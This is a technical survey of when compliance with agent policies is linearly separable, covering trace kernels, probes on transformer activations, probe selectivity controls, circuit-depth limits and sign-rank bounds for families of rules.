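| No message once a customer has withdrawn consent | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| Verify before the first disclosure | no | no | yes | 3 |
| No message while consent is withdrawn, but customers can renew it | no | no | yes | 3 |
| No message while the consent switch is off, and the log records only flips | no | no | no | 3 |

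Hayashi and Kamigaito prove that all six classes are linear with a construction that works for any n yes-or-no features. It gives each of the 2ⁿ combinations of answers its own coordinate, so a hyperplane can assign any verdict to each combination. For 20 features, this takes about a million coordinates.

They point out that the features themselves often suffice in practice. This is right for bans, such as "these two events must never be adjacent", but not for all the classes they list. The rule "exactly one of V and D occurs" depends only on subsequences of length one, but no hyperplane over those features can represent it.

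In one experiment, they generated sequences of 6 to 18 symbols, banned certain ordered pairs, and trained a logistic regression on features for all possible pairs. With error-free training labels, its accuracy was 100%. The feature set deliberately included the decisive pairs, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would discover them.

They also prove that no fixed, finite set of features works for every rule that a finite-state monitor can check. Their proof has a gap. They use the rule that a trace's length must be a multiple of m, and argue that fewer than m combinations of feature values can't be enough because the monitor has m states. But the single feature "the length is a multiple of m" decides that rule with two combinations. The number of states is a lower bound on the number of combinations only if a system updates the features event by event. The theorem is still true,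 because n features can distinguish at most 2 to the power 2ⁿ rules, and finite-state monitors can check infinitely many.

### A kernel for every finite-state monitor

An infinite set of features can make each of these rules linearly separable. *A Universal Kernel for Learning Regular Languages* (Kontorovich, 2007) constructs a single representation in which every regular language is linearly separable. A regular language is a set of traces that a finite-state machine can recognise.

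The construction uses one coordinate for each trace and one for each finite-state machine. A trace has a value of 1 on its own coordinate and on the coordinate of every machine that accepts it and has no more states than the trace has events. Suppose the monitor for a rule has s states. A weight on the monitor's coordinate correctly classifies every trace with at least s events. The finitely many shorter traces can be classified by weights on their own coordinates. So each trace has finitely many non-zero coordinates and each hyperplane has finitely many non-zero weights, even though the space is infinite-dimensional.

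The kernel is the number of such machines that accept both traces, plus 1 if the traces are identical. With two types of event, there are about 10²³ ten-state machines to check. Kontorovich had no efficient way to compute the kernel and conjectured, without proof, that none exists.

However, the proportion can be estimated efficiently by sampling random machines. Kontorovich proves that, for any two traces and any number of states, between a quarter and a half of the machines accept both, so a random sample gives a good estimate. About 4,400 machines of each size are enough for an error below 10% with 95% confidence.

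It isn't clear how useful such an estimate would be. For a pair of ten-event traces the kernel is about 10²², and the boundary in the proof depends on the coordinate of one machine, so a 10% error is far larger than the difference that decides the verdict. Boundaries that spread their weight over many similar machines may tolerate more error. Kontorovich leaves open whether a margin can be guaranteed in terms of the monitor's size.

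### A kernel on rules instead of traces

So far the points have been traces, and a rule has defined the boundary between them. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bortolussi, Gallo and colleagues, 2022) reverses these roles, so the points are rules and a trace defines the boundary. Signal temporal logic applies to quantities that vary continuously over time, such as temperature, and its operators can have time limits.

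In this logic a formula has a degree of satisfaction, called robustness, as well as a verdict. Robustness is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it doesn't. Suppose the total refunded in the past 24 hours must never exceed $500. If the highest total is $480, the robustness is 20, and if it is $510, the robustness is −10. Negating a formula reverses the sign of its robustness, and joining two formulas with "and" takes the smaller of their values. High robustness on one rule therefore can't compensate for a violation of another, as it could in a weighted sum.

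Bortolussi and colleagues represent a formula φ by its robustness ρ(φ, ξ) on every possible trajectory ξ, which is a vector with infinitely many coordinates. Their kernel is the average of a product:

k(φ, ψ) = average over ξ of ρ(φ, ξ) × ρ(ψ, ξ).

It is large when the two formulas tend to agree. The average gives more weight to simple trajectories, and in practice it is estimated from 10,000 random ones.

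For a fixed trajectory, the robustness of a formula is just one coordinate of the formula's vector, so it is linear in the vector. So is the expected robustness over a random process, which is a weighted average of coordinates. A trajectory therefore defines a hyperplane that separates the formulas it satisfies from those it violates. (The version they mostly use applies a further Gaussian transformation, which makes the predictor linear in a different space and cuts the error to about a third.)

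They trained predictors on 1,000 random formulas with known robustness and tested them on new formulas. The predictors correctly predicted whether a trajectory satisfied a formula more than 96% of the time, and their mistakes were mostly on formulas with robustness close to zero. They also made no mistakes in a test on three specifications from a 2020 verification competition. A few hundred training formulas were enough for good results, although the theoretical guarantee of an error within five percentage points of the training error would require around 650,000. In an earlier version, *A kernel function for Signal Temporal Logic formulae*, Bortolussi, Gallo and Nenzi (2020) found that one general-purpose kernel predicted the behaviour of three other random processes better than kernels built specially for them.

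These results are about new rules for a system whose behaviour on other rules is known. A compliance monitor usually checks new traces against known rules, so the accuracy figures don't apply to it.

### What trained networks keep track of

A designer can build a monitor's state into a representation. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, so their training favors keeping information about the past only where it helps with prediction.

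In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues tested what a model tracks in a simple case. They trained a transformer on the output of Mess3, a random process with three hidden states. An ideal observer who knows how the process works but can't see its state would assign a probability to each state and update the probabilities after every token. Each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle, and for Mess3 the points form a fractal. The researchers recorded the model's final activations at every position and found a linear map from them to the observer's probabilities. The map reproduced the fractal closely, and the pattern emerged gradually during training.

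A monitor's state corresponds to the special case of an observer who is always certain, so the probability vector is one-hot, with probability 1 on a single state. If a model represented the disclosure monitor's state with a probability vector of this kind, the probability of "broken" would be a linear function of its activations. But the result gives a reason to expect this only if the state affects the text that follows. If conversations continue the same way whether or not the agent checked the customer's identity first, storing that information does not improve next-token prediction.

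The geometry of the representation also depends on the layer. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that activations partway through a transformer trained on Mess3 form a fractal markedly different from the ideal observer's. Only the final layer's output matches the ideal observer's fractal. At the intermediate stage, attention has summed contributions from earlier tokens using weights that fall with distance, similar to the gap penalty in some rational kernels.

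*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that transformers represent independent parts of a process in separate, orthogonal subspaces, so the numbers of dimensions add rather than multiply. Each part needs one fewer dimension than it has states, so 37 three-state monitors would need 74 dimensions. In general, this compression loses information when the parts are correlated. It loses nothing for monitors whose states are known with certainty, even if several respond to the same events, because certainty about the joint state means certainty about every part.

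### Limits on tracking state

A transformer has a fixed number of layers however long the trace is, which may limit the monitors it can simulate. Consider a shop where five employees' keys hang on five numbered hooks. Staff sometimes swap two keys, and employees may take a key only from the hook where their own now hangs. A monitor for this rule has to track which of the 120 possible arrangements the keys are in. It can do this easily by processing one swap at a time, but a fixed number of parallel steps may not be enough for a long trace.

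The argument rests on two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve when each gate is a threshold function. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, but uses only simple gates with two inputs. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that fixed-depth transformers with realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking arrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If the two classes differ, no fixed-depth transformer can track the keys through traces of every length. Adding a linear probe doesn't remove this limit, because the probe is only one more threshold gate.

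Most researchers expect TC⁰ and NC¹ to differ, but nobody had proved it by August 2026. AI systems have since settled many old questions in complexity theory, but this one is probably still open. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from OpenAI's October release, and none of them separates the two classes. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, discusses the proofs that followed in November, including one that VP ≠ VNP (an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP), and doesn't mention a separation either. A proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't settle the question, because both classes lie inside P.

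Even if the classes differ, the limit applies only when the number of layers is fixed and the length is unlimited. Swaps can be combined in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps. A model can also write down the current arrangement after every swap, so each step requires only one update.

Ordinary temporal rules are within this limit. Fixed-depth circuits can recognise the set of traces defined by any formula of linear temporal logic on finite traces, even without threshold gates. The logic can't express the rule about the consent switch whose log records only flips, because that rule depends on whether the number of flips is odd. But threshold circuits can compute this parity in two layers, so that rule is within the limit too.

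## The view that some representation always makes the boundary linear

Products of conditions gave the shop's two rules a linear boundary, and monitor states did the same for temporal rules. Mathematically, every rule set has a linear boundary in some representation. Two representations from the earlier sections prove this. One gives every combination of conditions its own coordinate, and the other has a single coordinate for the verdict, equal to 1 for compliant cases and −1 for violating ones.

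*Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) applies this view to neural networks. It argues that a linear inequality, which cannot compute exclusive-or in two dimensions, becomes "a nearly universal classifier" in thousands of dimensions. The argument relies on Thomas Cover's theorem, versions of which several mathematicians had proved earlier.

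### Cover's counting theorem

There are 2ᵖ ways to label p points as compliant or violating. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the number of these labelings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate in N dimensions:

C(p, N) = 2 × [B(0) + B(1) + … + B(N − 1)],

where B(i) is the number of ways to choose i items from p − 1. The points must be in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent.

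Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. If a hyperplane that separates a labeling of the existing points can pass through the new point, shifting it slightly puts the new point on either side, so the labeling extends to two separable labelings. Otherwise it extends to only one. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1), and the formula follows.

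Activations often have 4,096 coordinates. A constant term acts as one more dimension, so N is 4,097.

| Examples | Share of labelings that a hyperplane can separate |
|---|---|
| 4,097 or fewer | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98.5% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,500 | 0.05% |

Perfect separation of a few thousand training examples is therefore no evidence that the activations encode the verdict, because a hyperplane would have separated the same examples just as well with randomly assigned verdicts.

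Separating the training examples perfectly is also weak evidence that a hyperplane will classify new cases correctly. With 4,096 or fewer examples, some of the hyperplanes that separate them perfectly would classify a new point as compliant and others would classify it as violating. If the training labels are chosen at random from the labelings a hyperplane can separate, Cover's formulas imply that about half of new points are still ambiguous in this way after 12,300 examples, and about a tenth after 45,000. Real data should be easier, because Cover did not account for cases in the same class tending to cluster or for training methods tending to put the hyperplane midway between the classes.

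The count also applies to curved boundaries, with N as the number of features. A quadratic boundary on 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million coefficients, so it can fit any labeling of that many examples if they are in general position for quadratic surfaces.

In four dimensions, a hyperplane can separate any labeling of five points in general position. The four cases in the midpoint test are not in general position, because they are the corners of a square and so lie in one plane. No hyperplane separates them correctly under the shop's two rules. Adding dimensions doesn't help if every new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones, because the two midpoints still coincide. If a model only added up one vector per condition, no hyperplane would separate these cases even in 4,096-dimensional activations. In practice, activations also reflect names, wording and length, which probably put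 most sets of transcripts in general position. A probe can then separate the training transcripts, but it may do so with details that have nothing to do with the rules.

### Universal kernels

Universal kernels extend the guarantee from finite sets to infinite ones. Steinwart (2001), in *On the Influence of the Kernel*, calls a kernel universal if linear scores in its feature space can approximate every continuous function on a compact (roughly, closed and bounded) set of inputs as closely as we like. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), is universal. Its value falls as the distance between the inputs x and y grows, at a rate set by σ.

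Suppose the compliant and violating inputs form two compact sets that don't touch. Then some continuous function equals 1 on the compliant set and −1 on the violating set. Some linear score in the feature space is within 1/2 of that function, so it is above 1/2 for every compliant input and below −1/2 for every violating one. If the score's weight vector has length L, the margin is at least 1/(2L).

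Micchelli, Xu and Zhang (2006), in *Universal Kernels*, show that a kernel is universal exactly when weighted sums of its features can approximate every continuous function. Christmann and Steinwart (2010), in *Universal Kernels on Non-Standard Input Spaces*, consider inputs that aren't vectors, such as text and graphs. Kontorovich's kernel gives a similar guarantee for traces and finite-state monitors. *Explicit Universal and Approximate-Universal Kernels on Compact Metric Spaces* (2025) constructs universal kernels that are intractable to compute, and tractable ones that are only approximately universal.

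The guaranteed margin is positive but can be tiny. For example, if a rule allows refunds of up to $100 without approval, $100.00 complies and $100.01 does not. With a Gaussian kernel of width σ = $100, the feature vectors for these two amounts have length 1 and are 0.0001 apart, so the margin can't exceed 0.00005. With a width of one cent, they are 0.89 apart. But then the vectors for two amounts five cents apart are almost perpendicular, so the kernel comes close to giving every case its own coordinate, and a verdict on one refund gives almost no information about the other.

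Universality has a practical benefit. Steinwart proved that a support vector machine, which looks for a hyperplane with a large margin, approaches the lowest possible error rate on a broad class of problems as it gets more examples, if its kernel is universal and the penalty on complex boundaries is well chosen. Polynomial kernels lack this guarantee and can do arbitrarily badly even on simple, noise-free problems.

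### The triviality objection

If every rule set has a linear boundary in some representation, we learn nothing about a particular rule set by finding that it has one. Linearity is then a property of the encoder, the map from cases to vectors, which may already compute whether each case complies.

Philosophers encountered a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Early answers required only some mapping from the system's states to the computation's states under which the transitions matched. With a free choice of mapping, almost any system could count as running almost any program. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), a series of "triviality arguments" to this effect convinced many people that the criteria had to be stricter.

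Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a version of this view for neural networks. Researchers test whether a network implements an algorithm by replacing part of its internal state with the corresponding state from another input and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The test needs a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues proved that for any network and any algorithm, some map passes the test perfectly, under fairly weak assumptions. One is that different inputs always produce different activations. In an experiment on identifying the indirect object of a sentence, nonlinear maps scored 100% on language models with random weights.

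The problem disappears if the maps have to be linear. The paper also found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed. The complexity of the required map is therefore informative even when some map is guaranteed to exist.

### What makes a linear boundary informative

An encoder can make the boundary linear by computing the verdict and storing it as a coordinate. The way to exclude this is to fix the encoder before anyone chooses the rule set. Requiring a wide margin isn't enough, because the verdict coordinate has a relative margin of 1, the largest possible. Requiring accuracy on new cases isn't enough either, because the encoder classifies those correctly too.

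Giving each case its own coordinate passes that test because it works for every rule set, but it fails the other two. Fitting a hyperplane to fifteen of the shop agent's sixteen combinations gives no information about the sixteenth, because its coordinate is 0 in all fifteen. The margin is also small. For n cases divided equally between the two verdicts, it is 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 cases. It is much harder to find an encoder that is fixed in advance and also provides a good margin, and the number of dimensions it needs depends on how many rule sets it has to handle.

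Another option is to limit how much computation the encoder can do, although even a small amount can change whether the boundary is linear. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a simplified transformer that reads pairs (x, y), which are true when y is the right answer for x. No hyperplane separates true pairs from false ones before layer normalisation, which here divides each vector by its length. After normalisation, a hyperplane does separate them, unless certain terms in the model's weights happen to cancel. True and false pairs produce vectors of different lengths, so dividing by length makes a coordinate that was the same for every pair differ between true and false ones. Normalisation is a standard part of transformers and nobody added it to detect truth, so the linear boundary is a finding about the model.

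### Control tasks and selectivity

A language model is an encoder fixed in advance if its training ended before a shop wrote its refund policy. But researchers train the probe on the model's representations afterwards, and a flexible probe may learn to separate compliance from violation even if those representations don't make the boundary linear.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by training the same kind of probe on a control task with random answers. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. Nothing about the language predicts these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The results below are for activations from ELMo,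 an early language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network did only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real tags, and it memorised most of the random ones. The linear probe was more selective, but it memorised many of them too. Dropout, then the usual way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably help. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

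For compliance, a comparable control would assign each scenario one random verdict and use it for every transcript of that scenario. If a probe did nearly as well on these verdicts as on the real ones, it might just be detecting which scenario a transcript comes from.

The control has to test for the shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The probes' AUROC was higher than this control's by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another, so the probes detect something besides position.

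Shuffling labels across the whole dataset is a much weaker control. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes sorted the evidence available to a model into three classes with 69–91% accuracy, and with shuffled labels the average fell to 33%. Shuffled labels have no pattern, so a probe of any size could only guess on new examples. The result helps rule out mistakes in the experiment but doesn't show which feature of the text the probe relies on.

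A probe can be highly selective without detecting compliance. If violating transcripts happened to have a more apologetic tone, a probe could separate them by tone, which is a general pattern and requires no memorisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. *Excess Separability* (2026) addresses this problem by adding a second control, the best classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of texts. A compliance probe should have to beat that classifier as well.

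### Description length and usable information

Some researchers object to control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they are too unlike real language, since the best strategy for them is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74% on random tags, which would make it very unselective, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone.

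Description length depends on how hard the verdicts are to learn as well as how accurately a probe predicts them. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the verdicts. The sender transmits the first few verdicts, and both train the same probe on them. The sender then uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch, and both retrain the probe after each batch. The description length is the total number of bits sent. A thousand verdicts decided by coin toss take about 1,000 bits with any probe, while a thousand that follow a rule the probe learns after 50 examples take far fewer. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) finds that this measure doesn't need the careful probe tuning that selectivity does.

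Usable information is how much a representation improves the predictions of a limited predictor, such as a single hyperplane. An encrypted copy of the verdict has full information in the ordinary sense but none that a hyperplane can use. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) cites a decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz that separates a probe's loss into the uncertainty of the labels, the information in the representation and the probe's own error. A language model's layers can't add information about a case beyond what the input contains, but they can rearrange that information so that a hyperplane can use it.

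### Comparing linear and nonlinear probes

If a nonlinear probe does better than a linear one, the extra accuracy may come from information that is present in a nonlinear form or from memorisation. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) therefore compared probes across 25 models by selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a control task with random labels. Linear probes were usually more selective. Selectivity was 0.4–0.6 for inflection, such as tense and number, but close to zero for the identity of a word, even where accuracy was 80–100%. Recognising a word is largely memorising one answer per word, which made the control task nearly the same as the real one, so the low selectivity doesn't show that the models lacked word identity.

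*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 17 properties of text and marked a property as nonlinear if a small neural network beat a linear probe by at least 0.03 AUROC. Six qualified on the Llama and Gemma models. However, the paper lists two of the six, legal formality and density of negation, among properties on which the network did worse, so at most four meet the criterion.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports a clearer gap between linear and nonlinear probes that predict from a model's activations whether it will answer correctly. For GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, linear probes had an AUROC of 0.64 and nonlinear ones 0.76. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't prove that the information is absent.

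*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures separability without training a probe. The measure is the smallest number of dimensions in which the two classes stay linearly separable after a random projection. By Cover's theorem, 2,000 points with random labels need about 1,000 dimensions. If the actual compliance and violation labels need far fewer, they are related to how the activations are arranged.

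### Verdicts that depend on missing facts

No representation can separate two cases with different verdicts if their inputs are identical, because both get the same vector. Suppose managers record approvals in a system that the shop's agent can't read. Two conversations about a $150 refund can then match word for word even though only one complies.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem. In one case, a user asks an office assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a planning document, "Team Reference Sheet", that only HR staff and managers may see, but nothing visible to the assistant mentions the restriction. The benchmark has 60 risky requests and 60 safe ones, which involve the same kinds of action with a permitted recipient or document. Each of five models violated policy in 54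 to 59 of the risky cases. These rates are weak evidence of the models' judgement, because the system prompt gave them no policies and told them not to ask unnecessary questions.

When Wu and Gong added general policies to the prompt, still without the facts about particular files and people, the violation rate fell from 95.3% to 40.7%. Part of the improvement may be general caution, since the reported errors on safe requests include only violations, not needless refusals. Some requests also contain visible clues. A simple pattern matcher that looked for signs such as salary terms and prices caught 40% of the violations with few false alarms.

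The paper's own checker, Sentinel, has access to the organisation's records on people and documents. It simulates each action and checks whether the result would break a rule. It was 93.0% accurate, against 68.8% for the pattern matcher, but the records were complete, which is a favourable condition.

The risky and safe requests in the benchmark aren't strictly identical, because the names of people or files can differ. An encoder could separate them by memorising which names have restrictions, but its copy of the records would go out of date whenever someone changed jobs. It is better to add the document's permitted audience and the recipient's role to the input. The rule "if the document is for HR only, the recipient must work in HR" then has the form "if a then b", and one hyperplane on those two conditions can separate compliance from violation.

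## The view that no compact representation serves many rule sets

When a shop changes its refund policy, it would like to keep the same language model and fit a new hyperplane to the same activations. This works only if a single representation, fixed in advance, provides a linear boundary for every rule set the shop might adopt.

### A table of rules against cases

We can write the problem as a table with a row for each rule, a column for each case, and +1 (compliant) or −1 (violating) in each cell. The representation gives every case a vector of d numbers. If the hyperplanes pass through the origin, each rule is a vector of d numbers too, and its score on a case is the inner product of the two. The sign-rank of the table is the smallest d for which every score can have the right sign. Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff (2016), in *Sign rank versus VC dimension*, define it equivalently as the smallest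 rank of any matrix of real numbers with the same signs as the table. (A constant term again counts as one more dimension.)

Margin complexity measures the same table by margin instead of dimension. If all the vectors have length 1, the size of a score is the distance from the case to the rule's hyperplane. A representation's margin is the smallest of these distances across all rules and cases. Margin complexity is 1 divided by the largest margin that any representation can achieve, with any number of dimensions.

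A table with a very low sign-rank can be represented in few dimensions, but the margin may be very poor. Suppose there are 1,000 rules and 1,000 cases, each case breaks exactly one rule, and no two cases break the same rule. If we space the cases evenly around a circle, a line can cut off any one of them, so the sign-rank is at most 3. But neighbouring cases are so close together that the margin is only about 0.000005. A representation with 1,001 dimensions has a margin of 1/3, which is almost exactly the maximum according to a bound in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026).

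### Forster's bound

Jürgen Forster published the standard lower bound on sign-rank in 2002. For a table M with R rules and C cases,

sign-rank ≥ √(R × C) / ‖M‖,

where ‖M‖ is the spectral norm, the most that M can stretch any vector. The norm is large when many rules give similar verdicts and small when they have little in common.

The proof compares two estimates of the average size of a score. Suppose some representation gets every sign right, and all vectors have length 1. Multiplying each score by the table's +1 or −1 and adding the results then gives the sum of the scores' sizes. ‖M‖ limits how much each coordinate of the representation adds to this sum, and all the coordinates together add at most ‖M‖ × √(R × C). Dividing by the number of scores, R × C, shows that their average size is at most ‖M‖ / √(R × C). This bound holds in any number of dimensions, so it also limits the margin.

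The second estimate depends on d. Forster proved that a linear map followed by rescaling can spread the case vectors equally over all d directions without changing any verdict (sometimes after a tiny change to the vectors). The squares of any rule's scores then average exactly 1/d. The size of a number between −1 and 1 is at least its square, so the average size of a score is at least 1/d. The two estimates can both hold only if d is at least √(R × C) / ‖M‖.

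The bound is high for the family of rules in which each rule lists some flags and requires an odd number of them to be set. The table below shows the case with two flags.

| Flags on the list | Neither set | First set | Second set | Both set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| first | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| second | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| both | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns, so they are perpendicular. The same is true for any number of flags. With n flags there are N = 2ⁿ lists and N cases. Each row has length √N, and because the rows are perpendicular, ‖M‖ is also √N. Forster's bound is therefore N/√N = √N.

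A representation needs at least 2¹² = 4,096 dimensions for 24 flags and 8,192 for 26. So activations with 4,096 coordinates can't provide linear boundaries for the whole 26-flag family, however the model arranges them. For 24 flags, no representation of any size can guarantee a margin greater than 1/4,096.

One coordinate is enough to encode compliance with any single rule in the 24-flag family. The representation needs more dimensions because it has to serve all 16.8 million rules.

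### Families that are easy to learn

The odd-number family is extreme, but high sign-rank is also common among families that are easy to learn from examples. The usual measure of learnability is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases to which the rules in the table can give every possible combination of verdicts. When it is low, a modest number of examples is enough to choose a good rule.

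Shai Ben-David, Nadav Eiron and Hans Ulrich Simon showed in 2002 that for most families with a given VC dimension, sign-rank grows as a power of the number of cases N. Their bound is informative when the VC dimension is at least 4. They concluded that a universal method that maps data to vectors and then applies a linear classifier can't preserve good learning guarantees in general.

Alon and colleagues sharpened this result and added upper limits. In a table with N rules and N cases, a VC dimension of 1 means a sign-rank of at most 3. For VC dimension 2, the highest sign-rank is between √N/log N and √N, up to constant factors, where √N is 1,000 for a million rules and a million cases. For any fixed VC dimension d of 2 or more, the sign-rank is at most about N to the power 1 − 1/d, so some compression is always possible. Alon and colleagues see this as a partial explanation of why linear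 classifiers work well in practice.

The high values come from a counting argument, which doesn't identify a particular table. One explicit example comes from finite geometry. The cases are points, each rule forbids the points on one line, and any two lines share exactly one point. With 995,007 points and as many lines, the VC dimension is 2 and the sign-rank is between 32 and 1,997.

### From a large margin to few dimensions

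A family with a large margin always has a compact representation. The argument uses random projection, which multiplies every rule vector and case vector by the same random matrix with d rows. With suitable scaling, the inner product of two projected vectors equals the original one on average, with a random error of about 1/√d. If d is large compared with 1/γ², where γ is the margin, the error rarely changes the sign of an inner product.

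For normally distributed random numbers, the chance that a given rule and case get the wrong sign is at most (1 − γ²) to the power d/2. A million rules and a million cases make 10¹² pairs. With γ = 0.1 and d = 5,500, the expected number of wrong signs is below 1, so at least one matrix gives every pair the right sign. A billion rules and a billion cases would need about 8,250 dimensions at the same γ. *Approximate is Good Enough* (Kamath, Montasser and Srebro, 2020) gives the general result that sign-rank is at most a constant times the square of margin complexity times the logarithm of the number of pairs.

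The projected vectors have the right signs, but some pairs may have hardly any margin left. Bangachev and colleagues show how to keep nearly all of it. They project only the case vectors and then choose a new hyperplane for each rule. A hyperplane with margin m exists exactly when the following test succeeds: reverse the vectors of the violating cases, and check that every weighted average of the resulting vectors is at least m from the origin. Every such average is close to a plain average of a few of the vectors, on the order of 1/m² of them. The projection therefore has to preserve only the lengths of these short averages, and their number doesn't depend on how many rules there are. (If there are fewer rules than cases, the two can swap roles.)

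### Are real rules this bad?

Forster's lower bound on the number of dimensions is high only for a very large family of rules. For R rules from the odd-number family, with all the cases included, the bound is √R. It therefore shows only that a thousand such rules need at least 32 dimensions. They never need more than 1,000, because each rule's verdict can be a coordinate.

Rule sets chosen from a fixed list are easier still, and sign-rank is no obstacle to representing them compactly. If 37 rules are available and each department adopts some of them, there are 2³⁷ possible rule sets, about 137 billion. With the 37 violation indicators as coordinates, a hyperplane can separate compliance from violation by counting violations of the rules a department has adopted. Including the constant term, 38 dimensions are enough for all 137 billion rule sets, and Alon and colleagues note that the sign-rank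 of this table is exactly 38.

The outlook is worse if the contents of the rules can change. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, study a family of ordinary-looking rule sets in Minsky and Papert's "one-in-a-box" form, with m requirements and several ways to satisfy each. Each member of their family fills the boxes with different attributes, and can ask for an attribute to be present or absent. They show that the dimension a single vector needs grows exponentially with m. (The proof draws on earlier work about functions with high threshold degree.)

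This is the best reply to the claim that hard families are artificial, although the theorem applies to policies much larger than any real one. Each requirement has 4m² options, and each option comes from its own block of 17⁶ attributes, so even a policy with two requirements needs 772 million attributes. The theorem does not specify the constant in the exponent, so it gives no figure for a policy of ordinary size.

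Agarwal and colleagues also show that the same family can be represented compactly if a rule set can have several vectors. They use one vector for each requirement and one for each attribute of the case, match every requirement with its best attribute, and add up the results. The total size grows only as m⁶. Taking the best match acts as an "or", which a single inner product doesn't provide.

### Few violations per case

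Another reply is that most cases break only a few rules. If no case breaks more than k of the rules in the table, the sign-rank is at most 2k + 1, however many rules and cases there are. This can be shown by placing each rule at its own point t on a number line and giving each case a polynomial that is negative at the rules it breaks and positive at the others. The polynomial needs to change sign at most 2k times, so degree 2k is enough. Its 2k + 1 coefficients form the case's vector, and the powers 1, t, t², …, t²ᵏ form the rule's vector.

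With k = 2 this takes five dimensions, but the polynomials have to turn sharply between neighbouring rules. For this construction with 1,000 rules, Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee a margin of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which ordinary numerical noise would wipe out.

The tiny margin results from using so few dimensions. With 1,001 dimensions, one for each rule and one for the constant, the margin for k = 2 is 0.26. A margin of about 1/(2√k) is always possible, and Bangachev and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k log n is enough to get close to it for n rules. If every combination of k rules can be broken together, a margin of that order requires a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k), so the number can't be reduced much further. A table with few violations per case can therefore have both a compact representation and a usable margin if it uses somewhat more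 than the minimum number of dimensions.

### Allowing some mistakes

Sign-rank requires every verdict to be right. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro find that the required dimension can be much lower if the representation can be drawn at random and each rule's hyperplane may have a small average error.

The reduction is easiest to follow when we know how often each case occurs. Two rules that disagree on very few cases can then share a hyperplane. If the VC dimension is low, every rule is within ε of one of a limited number of representative rules, whose verdicts can serve as coordinates. For some families of 2ⁿ rules with VC dimension 2, this takes a number of dimensions proportional to 1/ε², regardless of n, while exact verdicts need a number exponential in n. The margin improves in the same way.

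Randomness still helps if the representation has to work for every possible distribution of cases. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro give a family of 2ⁿ rules for which exact verdicts need at least 2 to the power n^(1/4) dimensions, up to a constant in the exponent. A random representation needs only about n⁴/ε. Each rule is a ranked list of exceptions, and each exception is an "and" of several conditions, so the rules look much like real policies. However, the construction uses extremely large weights, and its margin may be useless.

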